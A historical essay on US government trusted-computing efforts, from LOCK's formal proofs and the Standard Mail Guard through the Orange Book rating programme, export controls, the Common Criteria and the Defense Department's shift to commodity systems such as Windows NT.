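Assurance took about 18 percent of the hours that Smith recorded. If spending was proportional to hours, that was roughly $4 million of the $23 million. The proofs were expensive, but most of the money went to building a new trusted system.

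### How the mathematicians spent their time

The LOCK team's formal policy went beyond the Bell-LaPadula rules by using noninterference, a stricter condition under which nothing programs do at a high security level may change what programs at a lower level can observe. This let the proofs cover some covert channels, such as signaling by filling a shared disk.

Like SDC before Blacker, the LOCK team began with separate descriptions of the design for mathematicians and programmers, and found that the two groups could not work together. The team replaced these descriptions with a single one that programmers could read and mathematicians could easily translate into Gypsy, a formal specification language. An attempt to specify the detailed code in Gypsy failed because the software of the late 1980s could not handle anything so complex.

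About 61 percent of the Gypsy text consisted of lemmas, intermediate results needed only to get the automatic prover from one step to the next. The computations took so long that one mathematician ran three proofs at once on three machines. Some of the staff doubted that the prover was sound, but its proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with what it called journal-level proofs, which left out the lemmas and the obvious steps so that other mathematicians could review them. These gave more insight into why the design was secure, but a reviewer might miss an error that a machine would catch.

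### What the formal work found

Smith counted the flaws that the LOCK project found in its multilevel security mechanisms and traced each one to the task that uncovered it:

| Task | Share of flaws found | Share of the hours on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
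| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal tasks found 68 percent of the flaws and took 47 percent of the hours. The proofs look especially efficient on their own, but they require a specification, which also takes time to write.

The 68 percent figure makes testing look worse than it was. It is a share of the flaws the project knew about, so limited testing made it larger. LOCK began as research, and when time or money ran short, the team gave formal work priority over tests. It never systematically tested every kind of access between a set of security levels. When the developers of a later version ran such tests, they found numerous flaws in the multilevel security mechanisms that the formal work had missed.

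The team matched specifications to code only for LOCK's data structures and two of its services, but this still uncovered 18 percent of the known flaws. This supports Boyer and Moore's objection to proving only the design, because the gap between specification and program did contain security flaws. Most of LOCK's trusted code never received this check.

The formal work also came late in the project. Management feared that delays would get it cancelled, so the team did the proofs during system testing, when the code was nearly complete. A failed proof usually pointed to a design mistake, which was harder to fix than a coding error. Smith writes that this caused no major disruption, only the late changes common to most large software projects.

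### No A1 rating

LOCK was the National Computer Security Center's own attempt to go beyond A1, but the centre never rated it. Smith blames cost and schedule. Outside consultants chosen by the government had reviewed the finished formal specifications, proofs and covert channel analysis. But an evaluation team could still have demanded expensive revisions to the documents, or rejected design decisions that the government's project managers had accepted. Evaluation could also take years, as it had for Blacker. Secure Computing was a small new company short of money, and it could not afford to start a process whose cost it could not predict.

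It gave the documents directly to its customers. A military site needed official approval, called accreditation, before it could put classified data on a computer. Individual sites and the Defense Information Systems Agency based their approvals on LOCK's specifications and proofs and on extensive tests by outside contractors. These customers evidently valued the evidence behind an A1 rating more than the rating itself. This was practical because the customers were few and had experts to read the documents. A vendor hoping to sell to thousands of ordinary offices could not have done the same.

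### The Standard Mail Guard

Smith called LOCK "a solution looking for a problem." Like the VAX kernel, it was designed for time-sharing, which most offices had moved away from by the time the main work ended in 1991. LOCK had no graphics, and its designers had assumed they could add networking later.

Offices that handled classified data had meanwhile bought ordinary computers and built a separate network for each classification. People carried disks between the networks by hand, a clumsy practice known as "sneakernet", and staff on the Secret network were cut off from everyone else's email. In 1992 Secure Computing, which had added Internet networking to LOCK with its own money, showed that LOCK could pass messages between networks with different classifications. It then spent about $9 million over two years, under another government contract, turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard.

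Smith (1994), in *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard*, describes how the guard used type enforcement to put an assured pipeline between the two networks:

1. Ordinary commercial mail software receives a message from the Secret network and puts it in a queue.
2. A trusted program takes the message from the queue and runs it through the filters that the site has chosen. A filter might check the sender's name against a list, look for a line that marks the message as unclassified, or verify a digital signature.
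3. If every filter accepts the message, the trusted program relabels it and puts it in a second queue.
4. A separate copy of the mail software, which can read only the second queue, delivers the message to the unclassified network.

Even if the mail software was full of bugs, it had no way to move a message around the filters. Filtering also added fairly little delay. In tests, average delivery time rose from 35 seconds without filters to 44 seconds when the guard checked digital signatures.

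The high-assurance guard could ensure that every message went through the filters, but not that the filters were effective. The sender had to review each outgoing message by hand, and the filters mostly relied on labels or signatures from ordinary office computers, which had no assurance. A Trojan horse on a Secret workstation might hide data inside a message that the user had approved in good faith.

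### Twelve percent of the flaws

A second set of flaw statistics, from the mail guard, is much less favourable to formal methods. During a 90-day study, the developers, testers and formal assurance team together found about 205 flaws. Only 24 of them, or 12 percent, concerned multilevel security, the kind the formal work was meant to catch. (The abstract of Smith's 2001 study gives 14 percent, but the table and text give 12.) The assurance team found 39 flaws of all kinds, or 19 percent of the total, with between a third and a half as much effort as went into testing.

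This is consistent with the LOCK figures, since formal specifications and proofs again found about half of the multilevel security flaws. But 24 flaws is a small sample, and most of the guard's problems had nothing to do with secrecy. The formal work described which information could flow where, so it did not help with crashes, lost messages or slow performance.

These other problems nearly made the product fail. Smith writes that the formally assured LOCK was too unreliable for serious use. The first version of the guard had 1,531 recorded flaws, about 300 of them inherited from LOCK. Roughly half the work of turning LOCK into the guard went into speed and reliability, and only a quarter into new features. The final acceptance test took more than 500 hours. Sites would not have kept a guard that made their mail unreliable, even if it was formally proven, and hundreds of ordinary tests did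 more than the proofs to make it usable.

At first, the proofs also did not cover the filters, the most dangerous part of the guard. The guard was meant to move messages from Secret to Unclassified, which the labels forbid, so its software had permission to bypass them. The proofs for the first version established that the system enforced multilevel security except where privileged software, including the filters, bypassed it. In his 2001 study, Smith calls the formal analysis irrelevant at this stage and adds that later versions specified how the guard should behave, which made the proofs useful again. He was more positive in his 1994 paper, where he described the assurance work as showing that a message could cross only if the filters accepted it. The later account is more believable because in it Smith admits a weakness in the company's own product.

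The guard went into service in 1994. Cryptosmith's *LOCK* calls the project "modestly successful" and says there were a couple of dozen systems in military command centres. For 24 systems, the $32 million spent on LOCK and the guard comes to about $1.3 million each. No office would have paid that much for a mail gateway out of its own budget, but the government had already paid for the development.

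### Sidewinder

Secure Computing still needed other customers. In a memoir, a former employee recalls hearing that stock analysts thought the company would be worth more if it sold commercial systems. Boebert proposed building an Internet firewall, a computer that controls what passes between a private network and the outside world. Secure Computing announced it in late 1994 under the name Sidewinder.

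Sidewinder used nearly the same architecture as the mail guard. Secure Computing's *Sidewinder Type Enforcement* (1995) argued that many firewalls were open to the same attacks they were supposed to stop, and had been safe mainly because attackers were not yet familiar with them. Sidewinder's type enforcement confined each service to its own domain, so an attacker who broke into the mail program could reach its files but could not use it to take over the firewall.

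Sidewinder is the best example of a commercial product that came out of an A1 project. It kept type enforcement but did not have an A1 kernel. In 2003 it was certified at EAL4 under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book. EAL4 was the fourth of seven levels and did not require formal proof. Secure Computing, which McAfee eventually bought, had a real market for security equipment and could sell type enforcement without the proofs.

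### Type enforcement in Linux

From 1992 the National Security Agency worked with Secure Computing to add type enforcement to Mach, an operating system kernel from Carnegie Mellon University that was popular with researchers. They called the first version DTMach and its successor DTOS. Secure Computing's *DTOS Lessons Learned Report* (1997) describes a long-term plan to encourage commercial vendors to build strong security into their next operating systems. The prototype therefore had to run existing Mach programs unchanged and at similar speed.

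Commercial customers also had little use for rules about Secret and Top Secret data. In DTOS, the kernel checked every operation, but a separate component called the security server decided whether to allow it. A bank or hospital could therefore replace the security server's rules with its own without changing the kernel.

DTOS worked as a demonstration, but Secure Computing concluded that Mach's code was too complex and too badly structured for anyone to show that it was secure. Some of the new checks had to go inside the kernel at points where the original programmers had assumed that nothing could fail. If a check refused permission there, the kernel had no safe way to stop what it was doing. The developers left these cases unfixed, which was tolerable only in a prototype. They found similar problems in Spring, an experimental system from SunSoft, and SunSoft was losing interest in it.

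The NSA and Secure Computing then moved the design to a research system at the University of Utah, where it was named Flask. The NSA then put it into Linux, a free operating system that many companies were already using, to create Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux. Loscocco and Smalley write in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* that high assurance was not a goal of the research, although the team used formal methods to check parts of the design.

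The agency had paid for LOCK to exceed A1, and a decade later it was adding LOCK's best idea, type enforcement, to Linux, which could not have come close to A1. The trade was sensible because SELinux could limit the damage from a hijacked web server on ordinary computers, which a few dozen mail guards could never do. But type enforcement in Linux is only as strong as the kernel, and an attacker who finds a serious bug there can switch it off.

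Boebert was content to see the idea used this way, but in Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release*, he advised developers against building another general-purpose system that would make every application on it secure, which he said the whole Orange Book effort had attempted. He recommended stripping Linux down to build single-purpose machines such as mail and web servers.

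The NSA had larger hopes. In 2008 iaNews, an article on the agency's website, predicted that analysts who kept a separate computer for each classification would soon use one console costing $500 or less, with no special hardware or operating system. Smalley, one of Flask's developers, told the magazine that the technology could "guarantee" that sensitive data would not leak, which was too strong a claim because no one had verified the system's kernel. Others did take up Boebert's more modest suggestion. In 2013 the security firm Nexor announced an email guard built on SELinux and Red Hat's commercial version of Linux. The guard was also certified at EAL4.

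## The evaluation programme, "C2 by '92" and export controls

Secure Computing never put LOCK through an A1 evaluation because it could not predict the cost. This was awkward for the National Computer Security Center, which rated products to create a market for secure ones. The rating programme was as much a government project as LOCK or Blacker, and its founders had a clear theory of how vendors and customers would respond.

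### The ladder

The founders expected computer makers to climb from C2 to A1 as demand grew, with B1 as practice, and arranged the classes to make this possible. Schaefer, the centre's former chief scientist, recalls that a maker was supposed to be able to reach the lowest class in each division by extending a product from the top of the division below. A B1 system, for example, was essentially a C2 product with labels on some of its users and files.

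The founders also kept the number of grades small. A MITRE researcher had proposed letting each developer choose its product's requirements from menus of features and evidence. Roger Schell objected that procurement officers could write a purchase specification but could not compare technical designs, so they needed a short list of grades in strict order. Daniel Edwards modelled the grades' letters and numbers on bond ratings.

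According to Lipner, two 1982 drafts did not require B1 systems to enforce the no-write-down rule. The final version did, so that programmers would not have to write an application one way for B1 and another for B2. The change made B1 harder to achieve and was worth making only if many applications were going to run on labelled computers, so it reflects how common the drafters expected labels to become.

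The centre charged nothing for an evaluation, but vendors had to pay for the staff who dealt with the evaluators. The centre put successful products on an Evaluated Products List, which vendors could advertise and procurement officers could cite in their specifications.

### Seventy-six evaluations

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998. His account also allows a split at the end of 1990:

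| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 56 | 76 |

These are counts of evaluations, and some products went through several as new versions came out. There were therefore fewer separate products, especially near the top of the scale, where versions of SCOMP earned more than one of the ratings and a single Unix system earned two of the six at B2.

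Vendors reached B1 years later than the founders had hoped, and few went further. B1 was meant to train them for B2, B3 and A1, but they completed 28 evaluations at B1 and only 15 at the three higher classes combined.

The plan had assumed that commercial customers would want labels, giving vendors a large market over which to spread the cost. By 1990 it was clear that they did not. MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that companies had no system of clearances and classifications for the labels to represent. Banks cared a lot about security, but worried more about someone altering a record than reading it. The features of the C classes met most of their needs, and they did not mind the weaker evidence that came with those classes.

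Labels also gave military users trouble. Lipner cites the Military Message Experiment, in which a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model proved almost unusable for email at several classification levels. A likely reason is the model's no-write-down rule, which prevents someone who has just opened a Secret message from using the same program to send an unclassified reply, even if the reply contains nothing secret.

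### RACF and the "named objects"

The first public draft of the criteria named IBM's Resource Access Control Facility (RACF), an add-on that controlled access to files on IBM mainframes, as an example of a C2 system. In 1984 the evaluators surprised vendors by rating it C1. No other product ever received that rating.

Accounts differ on why RACF did not earn a C2. Lipner, relying on discussions at the time, says that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought clearing that data would slow the machine too much, although a competing product, ACF2, did it and earned a C2 at about the same time. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, blames the audit trail, which IBM let customers switch off to improve performance. RACF may have failed on both points, and in each case IBM had put its customers' wish for speed ahead of the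 criteria. Schaefer writes that he and the centre's director were more embarrassed than IBM was. IBM eventually submitted a full operating system, and the National Computer Security Center published its *Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA* in 1990, six years after RACF's rating.

IBM could have foreseen the RACF result by reading the Orange Book closely. Other disputes arose from unclear wording. C2 required discretionary access control over "named objects", with files and programs given as examples. The drafters had worked together for years and thought the phrase's meaning was obvious. But operating systems also have channels through which running programs send each other messages, and the criteria did not settle whether such a channel was a named object. If it was, the vendor had to add permissions and audit records to it; otherwise, two users could exchange data through it without any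 control.

Evaluators and vendors also argued about whether a C2 system could contain any objects without access controls, and how far login and auditing rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could read the printouts there. Much of this debate took place on an online forum that the centre ran on its Multics machine. The forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

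A rigid reading of the criteria could produce odd grades for the strongest designs. KVM/370, the kernel for IBM mainframes, kept virtual machines apart but could not identify the individual using each one. C2 and every higher class required the system to hold individuals accountable. Schaefer says the evaluators wanted to limit each virtual machine to one person. Without that restriction, a system designed to meet A1 would have received a D, the same grade as a product with no security at all.

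Vendors also had to write more documentation than they expected. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required a user's guide to the security features, an administrator's manual, records of testing, and a modest amount of design documentation. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much fuller design documents even for these classes. Lipner reports that vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, while the programmers worked without them. If so, the documents could help an outsider understand the product but could not have made it more secure.

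### The evaluators' reasons

The evaluators had a reasonable case for the extra documents, since they could not judge a system they did not understand. Lipner concedes that commercial vendors' own documentation was often patchy or out of date.

Schaefer explains why decisions took so long. Evaluators at first asked the Orange Book's writers what a disputed phrase meant, and found that the writers often disagreed. To treat vendors consistently, the centre began to record its interpretations and use them as precedents. Proposing, commenting on and revising each one could take weeks, months or years. Until an interpretation was settled, the evaluation team could not safely tell a vendor which way to design the product.

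Interpretations also tended to add requirements, a problem known as "criteria creep", so a vendor might have to meet new ones partway through an evaluation. The centre could have rewritten the unclear passages after 1983, but its managers refused because they feared that revising the text would delay its adoption as a Defense Department standard.

Too few people also knew how to build secure systems, and many of those preferred building them to evaluating them. The centre and its contractors therefore hired recent graduates, and vendors complained that these evaluators knew less than the engineers whose work they were judging. Schaefer had hoped the teams would help vendors fix design problems, but this rarely happened, partly because of legal worries about government staff directing a private company's work.

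Schaefer helped to run the organisation, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate these faults. He writes that some vendors cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete while the evaluators were still settling interpretations. By the time a product passed, customers could already buy versions several releases newer. The centre introduced a Ratings Maintenance Program so that vendors could update a product without starting again, but it covered only the lower classes. While Schaefer was there, the staff never agreed on how to apply it at B2 and above, where a fresh evaluation cost the most.

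### Buyers who asked for too much or could not ask

The Evaluated Products List was supposed to make it easy for an office to require the right grade of system. Schaefer describes an Air Force attempt to require a B2 system when Multics was the only one on the list. The procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Vendors were waiting for demand before they built B2 systems, but by this officer's reasoning no office could require one until at least two vendors had built them.

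Other offices asked for more than they needed. Many contracts specified A1 for computers in closed settings, where everyone had a clearance for nearly everything on the machine and B1 would have been enough. One demanded an A2 system, a class that did not exist, so that the system would not become obsolete. The centre's staff had to persuade such customers to accept lower grades. This fits the recollection at Honeywell that officials asked for strong security and later relaxed the requirement. Requests for A1 were therefore a poor guide to how many A1 systems offices would buy.

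Schaefer says that he and his colleagues could not get even the centre's own director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the list, including the centre's Multics machine.

### "C2 by '92"

By the end of 1986 vendors had completed only eight evaluations. In July 1987 the government tried to increase demand by ordering agencies and their contractors to reach C2 within five years. The order, *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (NTISSC, 1987), came from a committee that set security policy for federal computers. It applied to any computer that held classified or sensitive information and had users who were not all authorised to see everything on it. The centre promoted the goal with the slogan "C2 by '92".

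The committee's chairman, Donald Latham, had also approved the Orange Book as a Defense Department standard in 1985. That standard did not require any office to acquire a system of a particular grade. The new policy went further by requiring C2 protection, but it did not require an evaluated product, and an agency could grant written exceptions when the protection would cost too much, was technically unsound or would delay an important system.

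Lipner thinks the campaign worked, largely by default. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluations, so a government office could hardly buy one that had not been through the process. But the campaign seems to have worked slowly. Vendors had completed 30 evaluations at all classes by the end of 1992, and they completed 46 more in the next six years, after the agencies' deadline had passed. Of those 46, 28 were completed in 1994 and 1995.

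The effect of "C2 by '92" on security is harder to measure. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, argued that the campaign was one of the reasons Microsoft gave Windows NT stronger security than its earlier systems, and today's Windows descends from NT. A reader who had taken part in the programme replied that the slogan had done nothing to deliver assurance through evaluated products, most of which were in configurations too limited for real use. Windows NT illustrates both points. It had logins, file permissions and audit records, but MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996 its C2 rating applied only to a stand-alone machine with its floppy drives disabled, which few offices wanted.

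The campaign did nothing for the higher classes. An office that reached C2 had met the order. The policy said that a risk assessment might call for more, but somebody had to make that case and find the money. The order also covered some computers that held information some of their users were not allowed to see. C2 was a sensible minimum where all users had the same clearance and differed only in which files they needed. Where their clearances differed, the Orange Book's intended safeguard was labels, and a Trojan horse could defeat C2's owner-controlled permissions.

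Still, the campaign probably did not destroy the market for high-assurance systems. Lipner suggests that the centre shifted to C2 partly because so few products had reached the upper classes and because its leaders had begun to accept the practical limits of the Bell-LaPadula model. None of the reasons he gave for cancelling the VAX kernel in 1990 involved the C2 order. Most B1 evaluations came after 1990, so vendors were still adding labels. But Lipner records no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the shift.

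### Secure Xenix

IBM had begun its B2 version of Xenix before the government lowered its security target. In *Government-Issue UNIX?* (Luckenbaugh, 2025), a post to a Unix history mailing list, the project's lead developer recalls joining in January 1984, straight from graduate school. He grew impatient with his colleagues' analysis and wrote the mandatory access controls over a weekend.

The evaluation took much longer. Luckenbaugh remembers dozens of rounds of "bring me a rock", in which one person keeps fetching things and another rejects each one without saying exactly what they want. He says IBM gave up and sold the system to Stephen Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, in 1989. Lipner says IBM gave it away. They agree that IBM no longer wanted to market it.

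Trusted Information Systems acquired the system from IBM, renamed it Trusted Xenix and obtained two B2 ratings. In Yost's *An Interview with Stephen Walker* (2012), Walker said the company sold some copies but it was never a big seller. He remembered getting the rating in about 1985, which must be wrong, since IBM still owned the system then and Lipner lists no such rating by 1990.

Trusted Information Systems was probably as well placed as any company to sell a B2 system. Walker had started the policy of grading commercial products and knew the agencies that were supposed to buy them. IBM had already paid for most of the development, so Trusted Information Systems did not have to recover that money. The weak sales therefore suggest a lack of demand, although the personal computer system was probably also out of date after more than five years in development and evaluation.

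Walker's company did well in other ways. It advised vendors on getting their products evaluated, and it hired engineers from Digital who had worked on firewalls. Walker credited firewalls with getting the company to its stock market launch in 1996. Secure Computing had also turned to firewalls after LOCK.

### Export controls and the endorsed tools

One part of the government encouraged vendors to aim for A1, while another made the highest ratings less attractive through export controls. Lipner's complaint about State Department export controls, which contributed to the VAX kernel's cancellation, concerned systems rated B3 or A1. A vendor that moved up from B2 to B3 therefore had to do more work for a product that would be harder to sell abroad.

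MacKenzie and Pottinger give two reasons for the controls. Officials did not want foreigners to study secure American systems in detail, and they knew that foreign governments using such systems would be harder to spy on. The second reason was especially awkward for the NSA, which collected foreign intelligence and also ran the centre that was supposed to make secure systems widely available.

Export controls probably shrank the market, but they were probably not the main reason it was small. Trusted Xenix sold poorly even though its B2 rating was below the classes that Lipner complained about. SCOMP, with fewer than 30 sales, sold poorly even in the United States, where export rules did not apply. Digital had more to lose because it sold its ordinary VAX computers abroad, but export was only one of several problems with its kernel.

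Export controls also covered the software that vendors needed for an A1 rating. A candidate had to prove its design with a verification tool that the centre had endorsed, and there were three:

- **Gypsy**, from the University of Texas at Austin, which the LOCK team used.
- **The Hierarchical Development Methodology**, from SRI, which Honeywell used for SCOMP.
- **The Formal Development Methodology**, from the System Development Corporation, whose language Digital used for the VAX kernel.

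In 1980 Walker said that progress in verification mattered more than anything else to the spread of trusted systems. He later blamed the centre for holding it back. He said officials made the toolmakers spend their effort on converting the verification tools to Multics and "restricted who could see them or use them". He also said he had warned NSA managers to keep some technologies away from their own staff.

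Walker is persuasive about the wasted effort, since Honeywell soon dropped Multics, but the harm is harder to prove. The System Development Corporation's tools and methods improved a good deal between its failed early projects and Blacker, and proving properties of large programs would have been difficult on any computer. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that design proof was no more common in the mid-1990s than a decade earlier, but by then few vendors wanted an A1 rating, so they had little use for better tools.

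### The Common Criteria and the 2014 decision

The centre evaluated only American vendors' products. Canada and several European countries set up their own schemes, and an American company that wanted to sell a rated system in Europe might have to pay for a second evaluation there.

The Europeans also disagreed with the Orange Book's design. Each class combined security features with a required level of evidence, so a simple device with few features could not earn a high class even if its maker had thoroughly proved it correct. British critics in particular thought this was a mistake, because large systems with many features are the hardest to prove anything about. An American defender of the combined classes told MacKenzie and Pottinger that a program manager might not know what went into a B2 system but would know what to do with one. Schaefer still prefers the seven fixed classes, because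 buyers struggle to compare products when each has its own mixture of requirements.

The European approach largely won. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in 1999, let evaluators assess features and evidence separately. ACSAC's *Orange Book Pallbearer* (2000), from the security conference's December programme, gave Walker that title and noted that many people saw him as the driving force behind the book.

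Separating features from evidence could have helped makers of small, highly assured devices, but countries agreed to accept each other's certificates only up to a certain level. A vendor that paid for formal proof could not count on other governments to recognise the extra work. SCOMP had earned the first A1 rating, but BAE Systems (2012) announced a certificate for its descendant, STOP OS, at EAL4+, which did not require a formal proof. The company described EAL4+ as the highest rating that the international agreements recognised.

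Common Criteria evaluations at first resembled the old ones, with extensive design documents and frequent interpretations. From the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. By 2005 some national schemes had doubts about the process. They eventually decided that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and began to specify narrow sets of security features and the tests to check them.

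In March 2014 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, announced that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Such evaluations had been the centre's main work since 1984. Evaluators would instead run specified tests on particular features. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2025), which sets out requirements for these products, lists a significant revision in August 2015 and several updates since.

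## How commodity systems took the government's business

By the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million computers and 10,000 local networks, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Most of the computers were commodity systems, standard commercial products sold to a broad market. Few of them were the secure products the government had asked vendors to build.

The Joint Security Commission (1994), in *Information Systems Security*, blamed the government for the poor sales of secure products. Officials had promised to require vendors' secure products in government systems. Approval took so long that the products were obsolete by the time they received it. They often cost too much and did less than ordinary products, and the government did not buy them.

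Any single office would have had the same good reasons not to buy, and nobody had ordered it to keep the officials' promise.

### Computers became cheap

The case for multilevel security had rested on the price of computers. Few commands in 1970 could afford a separate mainframe for each classification, so people with different clearances had to share one. By the 1990s an office could put a computer on every desk. Meushaw and Simard (2008), who both worked on security at the NSA, write in *NetTop Eight Years Later* that even the national security community could not resist cheap Windows workstations, despite repeated warnings about the harm to security.

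Separate computers also removed the danger that Bernard Peters had described in 1967. A hostile program on one person's machine does not run in the same memory as another person's secrets, and it has no shared processor or disk to use as a covert channel. The remaining problem was moving information between classifications.

Some specialists had come to prefer separate machines too. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that computers whose processors handle several security levels at once seem to be either impractical or insecure. They wanted researchers to stop developing such computers and instead connect single-level processors through multilevel disk drives and network interfaces. Offices adopted the single-level processors, but most never bought the trustworthy parts to connect them.

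### A network for each classification

Most military organisations ran a separate network for each classification. Each network was "system high", meaning that every user was cleared for the most secret data on it. Karger (2005) reports in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors* that most classified defence systems still worked this way. His example is SIPRNET, the US Department of Defense's Secret network. It stores data marked from Unclassified to Secret, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance.

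Ordinary file permissions were enough on such a network, so offices could use commercial Unix or Windows. An office that used a C2 product also met the "C2 by '92" order.

In 1972 the Anderson panel counted duplicate computers as waste, and at the prices of the time it was right. The table below shows how cheaper hardware changed the calculation for an office of 20 people. It assumes that a 1970s mainframe costs $1 million, that a 1990s shared machine costs $60,000 with its terminals, and that an A1 machine costs $100,000 more than an ordinary one, to cover the buyer's share of the proof and evaluation. The figures are illustrative, and only the $2,000 price of a personal computer has a source. *Information Security*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gave that price for the computer and modem a hacker would need.

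| Situation | Separate ordinary computers | One A1 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s, three classifications, shared mainframes | $3,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 1990s, three classifications, a personal computer per person for each | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| 1990s, ten separate compartments, a personal computer per person for each | $400,000 | $160,000 |

On these assumptions, the A1 machine saves $1.9 million in the 1970s and loses $40,000 in the 1990s. The actual loss is larger, because the staff would want personal computers for ordinary work anyway. The table leaves out the cost of wiring and maintaining extra networks, which would favour the A1 machine, and the cost of replacing or rewriting software to run on the A1 machine, which would favour the personal computers.

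Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) also explains, without the arithmetic, that two computers on every desk were cheaper than a multilevel product where people worked at only a couple of levels. The table's last row describes the position of intelligence agencies. Their analysts combined material from many compartments, and a network for every combination was impractical, so these agencies kept looking for multilevel products. They were too small a market to support a line of general-purpose computers.

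Keeping networks separate caused problems beyond the purchase price of the equipment. According to Karger, each higher network needed its own copy of lower-level data, and staff had to carry updates across by hand. Some offices had to find room for four or five computers per person. Information also tended to become overclassified, because a Confidential file on a Secret network was hard to release to someone on a Confidential one.

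Separation also failed to keep out viruses, which could spread to more highly classified machines on disks that staff carried. A multilevel computer would not have stopped them either. In 1984 the virus researcher Fred Cohen showed that a virus introduced at the unclassified level of a Bell-LaPadula system could quickly reach every higher level, because the rules let high-level users run low-level programs.

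### Guards

Guards between the networks replaced some of the hand-carrying. Data is easiest to move upwards, from the low network to the high one, because an engineer can build an optical link with a transmitter on the low side and only a receiver on the high side, so that nothing can leak back.

Most network protocols require the receiver to acknowledge messages so that the sender knows whether they arrived and whether to slow down. An acknowledgement from a Secret network to an unclassified one breaks the no-write-down rule. Without acknowledgements, a trusted machine in the middle has to accept everything and store it, perhaps for days, until the receiver is ready. The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump used trusted software to handle the acknowledgements, but it could be no more trustworthy than the operating system it ran on.

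Moving information downwards is harder, because something has to decide what is safe to release. Cryptosmith describes three methods:

- **A person reads each file.** Word processors keep text that the author thought was gone, and a hostile program can hide data inside a picture. Security officers also reported that bored reviewers ended up approving everything.
- **The guard checks for a signed approval.** The Standard Mail Guard released email this way, with the weakness that it relied on ordinary office computers.
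- **Filters examine the contents.** This suits rigidly formatted records, such as those listing which forces are going where, because a rule can specify what each field may contain.

None of these methods was general. After the 1991 Gulf War, commanders wanted to turn highly classified satellite images into targeting orders fast enough for combat units to use. Officials were still approving such systems case by case in 2005.

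Guards nevertheless suited buyers because a site needed one per network boundary rather than one per employee, and staff could keep their usual software. Cryptosmith counts guards and trusted servers as the main successes of multilevel security. They were also among the few products in which an A1 kernel could still earn money, as GEMSOS and LOCK did. But a guard concentrated the risk in one device, which made it an obvious target, and there were few trustworthy operating systems to build one on.

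### Perry's order

On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry made buying commercial products the official preference across the department. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), told managers to specify the performance they needed instead of prescribing a design. If that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver.

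According to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*, the military had 31,000 specifications and standards, which prescribed in minute detail how firms should make and test products. Perry wanted to end this because "we cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector", as quoted in Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). The department expected the change to save close to $1 billion a year. For software, a department memo that Bassman reposted online stated a policy of using commercial off-the-shelf products whenever they met the requirements.

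Perry also told managers to challenge requirements, because he thought these led to unique military systems. An office that asked for an A1 computer was asking for such a system. Perry let the director of naval nuclear propulsion keep choosing reactor standards, but he made no such exception for computer security.

Perry's order probably did little to cause the failure of high-assurance products. Honeywell had given up Multics and Digital had given up the VAX kernel years before he signed it. His rules still allowed managers to demand strong security as a performance requirement, but managers who did so now had to justify a departure from the department's general policy as well as the price.

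The Joint Security Commission had proposed a different division of labour that February. It expected commercial firms to supply moderate security and wanted the government to pay for the very high assurance that firms would not develop themselves. It also recommended spending 5 to 10 percent of the cost of information systems on protecting them.

### Windows NT

The Defense Department had bought close to 100,000 copies of Microsoft's Windows NT by September 1995, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). NT's users included 1,400 people on a Top Secret network that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The National Computer Security Center had rated NT at C2 only on 31 July, so many of the department's buyers must have chosen it before it had a rating.

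The evaluators tested NT on two Compaq computers with the floppy drives disabled. This mattered because NT could protect files only while it was running. Anyone who could restart an ordinary PC could start it from a floppy disk, then read, copy or delete files without running NT's permission checks or audit log. Robert Wainright, a security consultant, did this in front of dozens of people at a defence conference in the spring of 1995, and left no trace.

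The rating did not cover networks either. Lee and Schell (1996), in *Network Security*, quoted the centre's own product list, which described the evaluated versions of NT as stand-alone workstations. As of May 1996 they could find no sign that a network evaluation had begun. They were writing for Novell, which was seeking a C2 rating for a rival network product, but the quotation is from the official list. (This was the same Roger Schell who had formulated the reference monitor. Even he was now working on a C2 product.)

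The Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran the department's networks, planned to put NT on every system connected to a sensitive but unclassified network of 6,500 nodes. A contractor it had hired to review NT concluded that the floppy problem meant NT could not provide C2 security. Sarah Jane League, the agency's chief information officer, had not heard of that conclusion. She said her agency looked to the NSA for authority on such matters, and the NSA had just certified NT.

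League used the rating as its inventors had intended, as a short answer for people who could not examine the product themselves. The rating was misleading because it applied to a machine that hardly anyone would install. Microsoft's certification manager said that administrators had to control access to the floppy drive, power switch and case, but security experts told Route Fifty that offices rarely took these precautions.

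Add-on cards that locked the floppy drive and encrypted the disk cost between $100 and $300. One firm said it had sold over 100,000 copies of a PC security product with floppy protection to defence customers in three years. The figure comes from the seller, but it suggests offices would pay for security that was cheap and let them keep their computers.

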